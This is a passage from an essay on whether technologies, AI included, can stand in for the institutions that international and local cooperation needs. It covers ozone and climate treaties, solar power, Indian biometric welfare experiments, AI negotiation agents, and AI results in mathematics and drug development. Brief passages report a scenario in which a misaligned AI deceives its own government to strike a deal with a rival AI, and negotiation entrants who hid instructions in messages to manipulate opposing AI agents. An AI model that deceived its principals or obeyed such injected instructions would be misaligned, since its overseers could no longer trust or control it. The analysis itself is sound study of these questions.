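The earlier example of ten identical countries shows how this works. A unit costs its provider 4 and gives every country a benefit of 1, so a country that joins a treaty and provides its unit loses 3. If trade restrictions cost each outsider 0.5 for every member, staying out costs 3.5 once seven countries have joined, so the remaining three will join. If a substitute cuts the cost of a unit to 2, a country loses only 1 by joining, and three members are enough to bring in everyone else. The substitute therefore makes the restrictions more effective, and the restrictions give companies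 a larger market for substitutes and a reason to make them cheaper. The Montreal Protocol was designed to get past the early stage, when few countries had joined, by taking effect only after 11 countries with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

Some of the remaining countries joined the Montreal Protocol because rich countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Monitoring has also helped. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

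Ozone and climate are a poor match for comparison because both the technology and the institutions differ. A few dozen companies made CFCs, which were a small part of the economy, whereas fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. The American government calculated in the late 1980s that the benefits of cutting CFCs would be many times the costs, even if the United States acted alone. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty to set limits on greenhouse gases, had no trade measures comparable to those in the ozone treaty. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 without a penalty.

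A later change to the Montreal Protocol offers a closer comparison. The first substitutes for CFCs included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so the fix partly replaced one problem with another, as Weinberg warned. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs through the same treaty, with the same fund and similar trade measures, and more than 160 countries have ratified the change. The institutions that protected the ozone layer can therefore limit a greenhouse gas if few companies make it and substitutes exist. This does not show that governments could have used them on coal and oil in 1997, because a government will accept harsh penalties for breaking a treaty only if it expects to be able to afford to comply.

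### Solar power, batteries and emissions

Cheap solar power is the optimist's best example. When governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, solar electricity cost several times as much as electricity from coal. Panel prices have fallen by about 20 per cent a year since 2010, according to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), and in much of the world a new solar farm now produces electricity more cheaply than a new coal plant. The cost of storing electricity in batteries has halved in five years, according to Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), so more of the solar power generated at midday is available in the evening.

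People now buy solar panels for their own benefit. The International Energy Agency's *Renewable electricity* describes businesses in Pakistan and South Africa that install solar power because the grid is unreliable. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts (GW) of panels in 2024, one of the fastest expansions anywhere. It has also been trying to eliminate polio for more than 30 years. The results differ because of the technologies, not the country's institutions. A vaccination campaign fails if it misses a few districts, whereas a solar panel works for its owner even if nobody else has one. But rapid adoption has raised costs for the customers who remain on the grid, because those who leave no longer help to pay for it.

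Solar power needed government support before it became a good purchase. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices to anyone who sold solar electricity to the grid, and German electricity customers paid well over €100 billion extra for renewable energy. Chinese manufacturers, also with state support, built ever larger factories, and costs fell as the manufacturers gained experience. A few countries therefore paid for an improvement that everyone could use, and later buyers in Pakistan benefited without needing any agreement with Germany.

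*Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* (Lempriere, 2026) reports estimates from Ember, a think tank, that the world added a record 647 GW of solar capacity in 2025. The increase in solar generation met 75 per cent of the growth in electricity demand, and solar and wind together met 99 per cent. Generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2 per cent, having previously fallen only in economic crises and after other one-off shocks. Electric vehicles replaced 1.8 million barrels of oil a day, or nearly 2 per cent of world consumption.

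Global emissions have barely started to respond. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent. Much of the projected fall comes from the war in Iran, which has made oil scarce and expensive. Coal emissions are still rising. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and peat fires, will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

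Both sets of figures can be true because electricity is only part of the energy people use, and total demand keeps growing. Carbon Brief reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. The other third still adds to total emissions, but these grew by only 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before, partly because less forest was lost. India's fossil emissions, by contrast, will probably rise by 4.4 per cent this year.

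Three obstacles now matter more than the price of a panel:

- **Grids.** A solar farm is of little use without a connection, and midday output can exceed what the cables can carry or customers can use. The head of the trade association SolarPower Europe, quoted in PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*, expects future growth to depend heavily on fitting solar power into grids. As its title indicates, the world may add less solar capacity this year than last.
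- **Permits.** pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026) lists permits among the bottlenecks that have replaced the cost of panels in a growing number of markets.
- **Existing fossil plants.** Suppose, with invented figures, that electricity costs $40 per unit from a new solar farm and $70 from a new coal plant. Nobody would build the coal plant. But if a coal plant already exists and costs only $30 per unit to run, its owner will keep running it, because the money spent on building it is gone either way.

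*The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, an essay published in Issues in Science and Technology in the early 2010s, argued that clean technology could become cheap without becoming cheaper than existing coal plants, and that countries would fight over who got to sell it. The Energy Transitions Commission now identifies old coal plants in Asia as one of the main problems, and several governments have put tariffs on Chinese panels and cars. The essay's advice held up less well. It recommended that governments largely avoid subsidising technologies already on the market, but such subsidies did much to make solar power cheap.

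The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that clean electricity could cut about 60 per cent of global emissions at little or no extra cost. The rest comes from activities such as aviation, shipping, high-temperature industry and farming, where the cleaner option usually costs more. A steelmaker or airline that switches pays the extra cost, but most of the benefit goes to others. Removing carbon dioxide from the air has the same problem, and the Global Carbon Project estimates that new removal methods offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions each year.

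### Features that reduce the need for cooperation

Several features of a technology affect how much its users and their governments have to cooperate.

| Technology | Who gains when one person or firm uses it? | What does partial use achieve? | How long must people keep it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine | The person vaccinated, and neighbours | Fewer cases, but no end to vaccination | Until the last case, usually easy to find |
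| Polio vaccine | The child vaccinated, and neighbours | Fewer cases, but no end to vaccination | Until the last infection, usually hidden |
| HIV treatment | The patient, and partners | Full benefit to each patient | For life |
| CFC substitutes | Mostly everyone else | A share of the benefit | Permanently, but cheap after the switch |
| Solar panels | The buyer, and everyone else | A share of the benefit | Decades, with little maintenance |

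Weinberg looked for fixes that require few decisions. Solar power has required many millions of decisions and spread anyway, because most later buyers gained from their own decision. A single decision to build a nuclear waste site in Nevada was much harder to carry out. The number of decisions seems to matter mainly when each one is a burden, as with remembering a daily pill. When people have to act against their own interest, it helps more if others can see who is failing to act, as scientists could with CFCs.

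These patterns come from five cases whose outcomes were already known, so they could be wrong in the same way as the theories that Geddes criticised. They also leave out much that affects adoption, including who owns the patents. But they suggest that inventors can aim for something besides power or low cost. Researchers have redesigned one of the oral polio vaccines so that its virus is less likely to regain its strength, and countries have used more than a billion doses since 2021. It has still started a few outbreaks where too few children were vaccinated. Other teams are developing a polio vaccine skin patch that could survive without refrigeration, and Gilead is testing a once-yearly version of lenacapavir.

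AI that speeds up this kind of research could reduce how much cooperation many problems require. It would be harder to eliminate the cost of closing a coal plant that still makes money. Solar power, including the batteries and cables needed to replace the plant at night, would have to become cheaper than the plant's fuel and running costs. Otherwise, someone would have to pay the owner to close the plant or pass a law requiring it.

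## Experiments on technology that does an institution's work

Institutions have to do the work of paying a coal plant's owner to close it, or of passing and enforcing a law that requires it. Reactors, seeds and solar panels can't do that work, but an AI might. This is the strongest objection to judging AI by the record of earlier technologies, many of which stalled because they needed officials, negotiators or inspectors who were missing or unwilling. If an AI can run a benefits programme, negotiate a treaty and check that everyone complies, it could do the institutions' work as well as invent the technology, and that record would be a poor guide to what AI can achieve.

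### The case that AI is different

In his 2025 post *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, the AI researcher Stephen Casper compared AI with nuclear technology, which reliably produces power or destroys cities as its users wish. Nuclear war remains a danger because of institutions, and Casper expects AI to be dangerous for the same reason, even if it does what its users want. A reader on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, replied that the comparison fails once AI systems are far more competent than people. The reader called most coordination problems "things you can solve by being smarter" and expected such systems to make most present worries about institutions obsolete, if people could align or control them.

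Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan, predicted that the future would bring "AI as governments", not merely AI in government, in remarks quoted in an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* explains in more detail how AI might replace some of what governments do. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were free, a polluter and its neighbours could agree on a payment that left both better off, without a regulator. In practice, the transaction costs of finding everyone affected, settling the terms and enforcing them are too high.

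Krier would give everyone a personal AI agent to do the bargaining. A delivery truck's agent would see that a family whose child has asthma charges a high fee for diesel fumes on its street, and would compare the fee with the cost of another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could agree almost instantly on a price for accepting them. *The Coasean Singularity*, a paper by economists, also predicts that AI agents will cut transaction costs dramatically, and Obadia (2026) has designed a programme for the British research agency ARIA around the same idea.

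*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, applies this to international politics. In one of its two endings, an American AI and a Chinese AI, both far more capable than people, negotiate a treaty. Neither trusts the other, so they jointly design Consensus-1, an AI whose overriding goal is to enforce the treaty, and chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries then replace their old chips with the new ones. Kokotajlo and his colleagues do not recommend this course of events, but the treaty they describe has an enforcer that neither side can bribe or overrule, which no treaty has ever had.

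The objection is serious because if an AI improved institutions as well as capability, institutions would no longer be the limiting factor. Nobody has tested anything like Consensus-1. But simpler machines have been doing small parts of an institution's work for years, such as checking identities and recording workers' attendance, and economists have run field experiments on several of them in India.

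### Four experiments in India

India's rural employment scheme guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials record who has worked, and in the past some kept part of the wages or claimed wages for people who had not worked. The state of Andhra Pradesh began paying these wages, and its pensions, with smartcards that confirm a recipient's identity by fingerprint. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, got the new system.

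After two years, only about half of the payments in these subdistricts used smartcards, but workers on average spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment and received it six to ten days sooner. Households earned 24 per cent more from the employment scheme, although the government spent no more on it, because the estimated share of money that went missing fell from about 31 per cent to 18 per cent. More people also got work, apparently because officials could no longer easily report work that hadn't been done and so had to provide real work. The time workers saved was worth about $4.5 million, slightly more than the $4 million it cost to introduce and run the system for the employment scheme.

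The state had moved payments to bank employees hired in or near each village and introduced the fingerprint check at the same time. In villages that switched, payments became faster for people with and without cards, so the reorganisation probably explains the speed. Theft fell only among people who had cards, which suggests that the fingerprint check was responsible. This comparison was not randomised, but it is the best evidence in the four experiments that a machine can replace part of an institution. Workers no longer needed an honest clerk to confirm who they were, though they did need a government that wanted the system to succeed. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that Andhra Pradesh has better administration than many Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project.

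In Jharkhand, a poorer state, a similar technology did much more harm. The government required fingerprint checks at the shops that distribute subsidised food, and households had to link their ration cards to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports on another randomised rollout, with more than 15 million people in the areas that got the checks first. The checks alone did not reduce theft. A shopkeeper can check a genuine customer's fingerprint and still hand over less than the full ration. Households that had not yet linked an identity number received about 10 per cent less food.

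The state then used the electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced its deliveries by that amount. Theft fell substantially, but legitimate beneficiaries also received less grain, probably because some shopkeepers had already sold the missing grain and passed the loss on to customers. During the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

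The other two experiments both took place in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan with the help of the same charity, Seva Mandir. The charity ran single-teacher village schools, where teachers were absent about 42 per cent of the time. In the experiment that Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan reported in 2012, Seva Mandir gave cameras with tamper-proof clocks to about 60 randomly chosen schools. A pupil photographed the teacher with the class at the start and end of each day, and the teacher's pay depended on the number of days with valid photographs. Absence fell by half, and pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations. The researchers attribute the change mainly to the pay and not to the feeling of being watched.

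Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster (2008) tried something similar with government nurses, who were absent even more often. The nurses had to stamp a register with a time-and-date machine at set hours. Seva Mandir collected the records, and the district's health administration agreed to cut the pay of the worst offenders. Attendance roughly doubled at first. Then the administration began excusing nurses for more and more days, and within 18 months the scheme no longer had any effect.

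| Experiment | What the machine checked | Who acted on its records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartcards, Andhra Pradesh | Identity of people collecting wages and pensions | Bank employees and the state government | Faster payment and less theft |
| Fingerprints, Jharkhand | Identity of people collecting food | Shopkeepers and the state government | Eventually less theft, but many rightful claimants lost food |
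| Cameras, Rajasthan | Teachers' attendance | The charity that employed the teachers | Absence halved |
| Time stamps, Rajasthan | Nurses' attendance | The government's health administration | Early gains, then nothing |

In Rajasthan, these differences depended on whether the people who could overrule the attendance records wanted to do so. The quality of the machines does not explain them, since a time stamp proves that a nurse was present about as well as a photograph proves that a teacher was. The charity wanted its teachers in school, but the health administration had to keep working with its nurses and faced little pressure to be strict, because most villagers had already turned to private healers.

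Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand also differed in how they treated people whose check failed or had never been set up. A worker in Andhra Pradesh without a card still got paid, while a family in Jharkhand could go home without food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar later drew on both cases to advise governments to provide an offline fallback, and to use fingerprint checks to make life easier for claimants before trying to save money with them.

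A modern AI could have prevented some of the harm in Jharkhand. It could have found the households with no linked ID number before the checks began, phoned them, and recognised people whose fingerprints the scanner could not read. It would have been harder for an AI to help with the nurses. It would have detected the growing number of excused days within weeks, but the officials who were excusing the nurses already knew about them. It could have done better if it had decided which absences to excuse, but someone with authority over the health administration would first have had to transfer that power from the administration to the AI.

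The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute raises two further doubts about AI administrators. First, people whose careers depend on a measurement learn to manipulate it. When China's leaders promoted provincial officials for economic growth, some officials falsified the growth figures, and the essay predicts that officials will also try to falsify whatever documents an AI reads. Second, administrators have to choose between goals that can't be measured on the same scale. In the 1930s, the American agency that created jobs for the unemployed had to weigh immediate relief against stimulating the economy, and no calculation could determine how much weight each deserved.

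The point about manipulation fits the Indian evidence well. The point about goals is weaker, because human officials have no objective way to compare such goals either, and an AI might choose at least as sensibly. But people who lose from a decision may be less willing to accept it from an AI, particularly one their opponents set up.

These four experiments show that better information about cheating helps only when someone with power wants to stop the cheating. They involved simple machines in one country, so they can't show what a very capable AI would achieve.

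### Why parties fail to agree

Benefit payments and school attendance are cases where a government or charity has already decided what should happen. Most global problems need an agreement first, and there are four common obstacles to reaching one:

- The parties may not know of a deal that all of them would prefer.
- They may know that one exists, but find that bargaining costs more than the deal is worth.
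- They may be unable to make binding promises, so that each expects the other to cheat.
- Their interests may really conflict, so that any change that helps one party harms another.

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the political scientist James Fearon, who traced many wars to problems with sharing information and making reliable commitments. Fearon's reasoning starts from the losses that fighting causes. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each would win a war half the time, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. War is then worth 30 to each country on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30. If they fight anyway, something must be preventing them from finding such a division or from trusting each other to respect it.

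It matters which obstacle is responsible, because "being smarter" helps with some of them much more than with others.

### Finding a deal

The best evidence that AI can help people find common ground comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. In small groups, people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's shared view, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings to choose the draft that would win a vote. The members then criticised that draft, and the AI revised it.

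The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Members of a group also tended to hold more similar views afterwards. Successful statements included points made by dissenters, so the AI had not simply sided with the majority. The results were much the same in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

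A preference of 56 per cent is a small margin, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. But the AI could handle thousands of groups at a time, while a professional mediator can handle only a few. The more important limit is that participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Agreeing that a government should do more about climate change is much easier than agreeing on who will pay for it.

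Another experiment suggests that agents sometimes fail to cooperate because they don't foresee the consequences of their actions. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built in 2024, five AI agents share a lake containing 100 tonnes of fish. Whatever they leave in the lake doubles each month, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent catches 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake is full again by the next month, so they can keep fishing at that rate indefinitely. If each catches 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow back to only 50.

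Most models overfished the lake until the stock collapsed. Even the best sustained the shared resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs, partly because many could not predict how their catches would affect the stock. They did much better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did, and worse when they could not communicate. This supports the LessWrong reader's view, since a model that predicts better should avoid more of these collapses, and today's models predict far better than those of 2024.

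### Making bargaining cheaper

In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did better overall, as warm human negotiators often do, while domineering agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the gains. Some entrants hid instructions in their messages to manipulate the other side's AI, a tactic that does not work on people.

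Other studies from 2025 found that AI agents made expensive mistakes. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had agents bargain over consumer goods and found that weaker models got worse prices and sometimes spent more than their budget. In a simulated marketplace built by Microsoft researchers, agents favoured the first offer they received so strongly that a seller's speed mattered 10 to 30 times as much as its quality. These agents are now old, and developers can probably correct such errors. There is therefore fairly good evidence that AI makes negotiating cheap, but weaker evidence that ordinary people would get good terms.

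Making negotiation easier can also create new problems. *The Coasean Singularity* predicts both efficiency gains and some losses from new frictions. A reader of Krier's essay cited job applications as an example. Now that AI can tailor a CV to every vacancy, employers receive far more applications, and an application no longer shows that the applicant really wants the job.

Lowering the cost of bargaining can help solve the kind of problem Coase described, but how far depends on who holds the rights at the start. Suppose a factory has the right to emit fumes. Doing so earns it $1 million but does $150 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $1.5 million in total. The residents could pay the factory $1.2 million to stop, which is $120 each, and everyone would gain. But if taking part also costs each resident $40 in time and trouble, each spends $160 to avoid $150 of harm, and the deal is not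 worth making. If AI agents cut that $40 to $1, each resident's total falls to $121 and the deal becomes worthwhile.

However, clean air is a public good. A resident who refuses to pay will still breathe it if the others pay, and so gains $150 instead of $30. The agents could prevent this by making every payment conditional on all the others. But then any resident could block the deal by claiming not to mind the fumes, and might do so hoping for a smaller bill.

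Better negotiators don't necessarily remove this problem. In 1990, the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as a group grows if each member has a veto and only that member knows what the good is worth to them. This can happen even if the good is certainly worth its cost. An AI agent that serves its client faithfully will keep the client's true limit secret, as a good human negotiator would.

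Krier discusses a similar problem, in which homeowners demand absurd sums before they will accept a new building. His first remedy is a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters a minimum price and all receive the same payment, so that no one gains by exaggerating. But if every owner has to agree, the payment must be at least as high as the highest minimum. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 each and the tenth would accept $50,000. Paying each owner their minimum would cost the developer $140,000, but paying them all the same amount would cost $500,000, so a building worth $300,000 to the developer would not go ahead.

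Krier's other remedies include taxing owners on the value they claim, so that a false claim becomes expensive. This could work, but it needs an authority that can impose the tax on people who never agreed to it. He accepts that his system needs a state. Courts must enforce the agents' contracts, and he regards the choice of who starts with which rights as political.

### Keeping promises

Some deals fail even when everyone knows the terms and bargaining takes no effort. Suppose that one of Fearon's two countries is growing stronger and next year would win a war nine times out of ten. Its rival could then expect a net loss from fighting, so it would have to accept almost nothing. The growing country might promise it 40 of the disputed 100, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. The weaker country may therefore prefer to fight now, for an expected 30, even if both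 governments understand all this.

An AI could help if it made promises verifiable or enforceable. 80,000 Hours suggests systems that monitor compliance impartially, or that let a country prove to another, without revealing its other secrets, that it is not building a particular weapon. The legal paper *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their government except where an order would break a designated treaty. If a country's armed forces depended on such agents, its promise not to attack would be much more believable.

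But the rival would have to know that the country really was using those agents, had not secretly retrained them and had no others in reserve. *AI 2027* relies on special chips and mutual inspection for this. Earlier in the story, engineers on both sides think they could probably verify a treaty, but the governments don't make one because neither wants to be seen giving in or fully trusts the methods. The later treaty succeeds partly because the Chinese AI is misaligned and deceives its own government about what it has agreed. That is a deal between two AIs against the interests of one of the countries, which is not what people usually hope for from aligned AI.

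The same team has since published a scenario of what it thinks should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China first reach a verified deal to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. So in the team's preferred future, governments have to solve a very hard coordination problem before they have a superintelligence to help them.

Some experimental evidence bears on whether AI agents will set up enforcement for themselves. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so in a full group of seven, an agent got back about 0.23 tokens for each one it gave. Each round, agents also chose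 between a group with no sanctions and one whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each agent would end a round with 52 tokens if everyone joined the group with sanctions and gave everything, and with 40 if nobody gave anything.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of the group with sanctions | Share giving 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Not available |
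| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | nearly 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |

The models trained to reason at length before answering (o1 and o3-mini) contributed less than every ordinary model tested. They more often calculated that contributing less would earn them more. This is true for a single round, but acting on it made their groups poorer. The ordinary models cooperated mostly by rewarding one another, whereas people used punishment more than rewards.

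More reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. o3-mini contributed more on average at high effort than at low, but it still earned only 37 tokens a round, less than if everyone had given nothing, probably because its agents spent so much on punishment. The agents could not talk, and their names changed every round, so none could build a reputation. Nobody had told them whose interests to serve. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones might behave quite differently.

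Even so, comparing this game with GovSim suggests that intelligence helps a group avoid mistakes but can't guarantee that its members will give up an advantage. On GovSim's lake, agents that understood the situation better did better, because overfishing soon hurt everyone, including the agent that overfished. In the public-goods game, an agent that understands the incentives also sees how to profit from the others' contributions. To give up that advantage, members need a reason to expect the others to do the same, and researchers have not yet shown that AI can provide one between real rivals.

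### Real conflicts of interest

In the nurses' case, patients wanted nurses at work, but the nurses were better off being paid to stay at home, so there was no overlooked bargain for a clever mediator to find. An AI might design a compensation scheme, such as higher pay for better attendance, but the government would have to find the money and be willing to spend it. If a change does more good than harm overall, the winners can in principle compensate the losers. Otherwise, or if a party cares about something that money can't replace, there may be no agreement to find.

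AI can reduce conflicts that rest on false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. A parent who refuses the polio vaccine because of a rumour might respond to such a conversation. But the gunmen who kill vaccinators might not, and AI can also spread the rumour.

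In a real conflict, a better negotiating agent mostly changes who wins. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger model got the better price. In *AI 2027*, the American side has more power and gets most of the resources in space. Krier admits that a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because they need cash. He proposes subsidised agents for people who can't afford good ones, which would help with unequal negotiating skill but not unequal wealth. 80,000 Hours thinks that tools for negotiation and forecasting will do more good than harm, but warns that a group with far better tools than its rivals could use them to seize power.

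Krier also sets aside people who do not want to bargain at all. No offer would dissuade someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen, so Krier leaves stopping such people to the state.

### Agents and the people they serve

Some alignment researchers argue that cooperation among reasonably aligned AIs will be much like cooperation among people. An AI that does what its government wants takes on that government's interests, including its reasons not to cooperate. In the earlier example of ten countries, a country that contributes a unit gives up 4 and gets back 1, for a net loss of 3. An AI aligned with one selfish country would advise it not to contribute, and would be disobeying if it contributed anyway. An AI devoted to everyone's good might contribute even if the country didn't want to, but it would then be governing the country.

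The argument is persuasive about what the agents would want, but less so about what they could promise. A program's code can be inspected in a way that a person's intentions can't. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a prisoners' dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. If both players submit the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise don't", both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program, even if they play only once.

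The same idea could work for the ten countries. Suppose each country hands its decision to a program that contributes only when all ten programs are the same. Each country then gains 6 by taking part, and if any country holds back, the others contribute nothing, so no country could free-ride. Reactors and seeds offered nothing like this, so this is the strongest case for the objection that AI differs in kind. But every government would still have to agree to be bound, and there would have to be proof that the program each one shows is the one that will act.

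A country could also use the technology to bind itself to refuse. Suppose one of the ten installs a program that will never contribute, and proves this to the others before they choose their own programs. If the other nine go ahead without it, each still gains 5, while the country that refused gains 9. Every country would therefore want to be the first to refuse, and if several commit to refusing at once, there could be no deal.

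## What AI had changed by late 2026

By December 2026 AI was producing results in many fields, though programs that bind governments to a treaty were still hypothetical. How much good those results had done depended partly on how many further steps each field required and who could delay them.

| Field | What the AI produces | What has to happen next | Who can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof | A computer checks it, then someone finds a use for it | Hardly anyone |
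| New drugs | A molecule | Trials, approval, manufacture and payment | Regulators, hospitals and insurers |
| Prescribing | A decision about one patient | Permission to act without a doctor | State licensing authorities |
| Emissions | Better designs and controls | Owners install and use them | Utilities, regulators and customers |
| Business | Text, code and analysis | Firms reorganise their work | Managers and staff |
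| Aid projects | Advice | Someone helps people to act on it | Governments, funders and local staff |

### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. They include complete solutions to 63 per cent of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. An average result took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Even if each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total would be only about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

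On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used unreleased Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The recent annual rate is therefore 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the old average. Amodei forecast a tenfold increase in major discoveries in biology. AI has already produced a larger increase in mathematics.

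These results faced very few obstacles. Referees normally take months or years to check a long proof. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, can replace most of that work, and 42 per cent of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. The Lean check of the Riemann proof took less than 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator. AI can also translate ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that this was changing the field.

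These results did not require anyone's agreement. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", but the proofs were already public. Aaronson (2026) replied in *The Mathocalypse* that problems are there for anyone to solve and that a ban would be unenforceable. The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules predate AI, so it has not decided who should receive its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but this delays only the award.

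The benefit to people outside mathematics is much less clear. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners perform constantly. By its formula, it would save less than a trillionth of the work on a billion data points. Aaronson expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them, but almost nobody understood them at the time. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. She found the AI's proof of it impossible to read without AI help.

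In cryptography, where new mathematics can quickly have practical effects, AI may do harm before it does good. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Anthropic's unreleased models found theoretical flaws in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finding such a flaw requires nobody's consent, but everyone who relies on the encryption has to work to replace it, which is the asymmetry that worried Jones.

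### A drug in trials

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports that about five million people have it and that median survival is two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. An article on Springer Nature Communities puts the early stage of the company's drug discovery at about 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

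Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase III trial, normally the last stage before approval. Zuojun Xu of Peking Union Medical College Hospital, who leads the trial, expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

The time needed for trials and approval limits how much faster discovery can speed up drug development. Amodei says that trials and approval usually take seven to eight years. If discovery takes two and a half years and trials and approval take seven, cutting discovery to 13 months shortens the whole process by only 15 per cent. If discovery takes four years and trials and approval take eight, the same cut saves 24 per cent. Even instant discovery would save only a quarter to a third of the total time in these cases.

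Some of the remaining delay produces knowledge. Rentosertib's previous trial had 71 patients at 22 centres and lasted 12 weeks, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from Xu's hospital, PUMCH. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This result is encouraging, but it comes from very few patients.

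An earlier drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, had also looked promising in a 12-week trial of 23 patients. Its makers tested it on more than a thousand people and stopped testing in 2021, because it did not slow the disease and somewhat more patients died on it than on the placebo. Rentosertib's new trial will compare it with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, which should show whether the early gains last.

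Other delays add no evidence about the drug. Each patient takes it for one year, so most of the three to four years must go on recruiting patients, analysing results and getting approval. The 320 patients are spread over 47 centres, about seven each, and every hospital has its own paperwork. Around half of the people diagnosed today, perhaps more, will die before the drug could be approved. Reducing these delays would help them, but testing the drug for less time might not, since rentosertib could still fail as ziritaxestat did.

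### Amodei's case for faster approval

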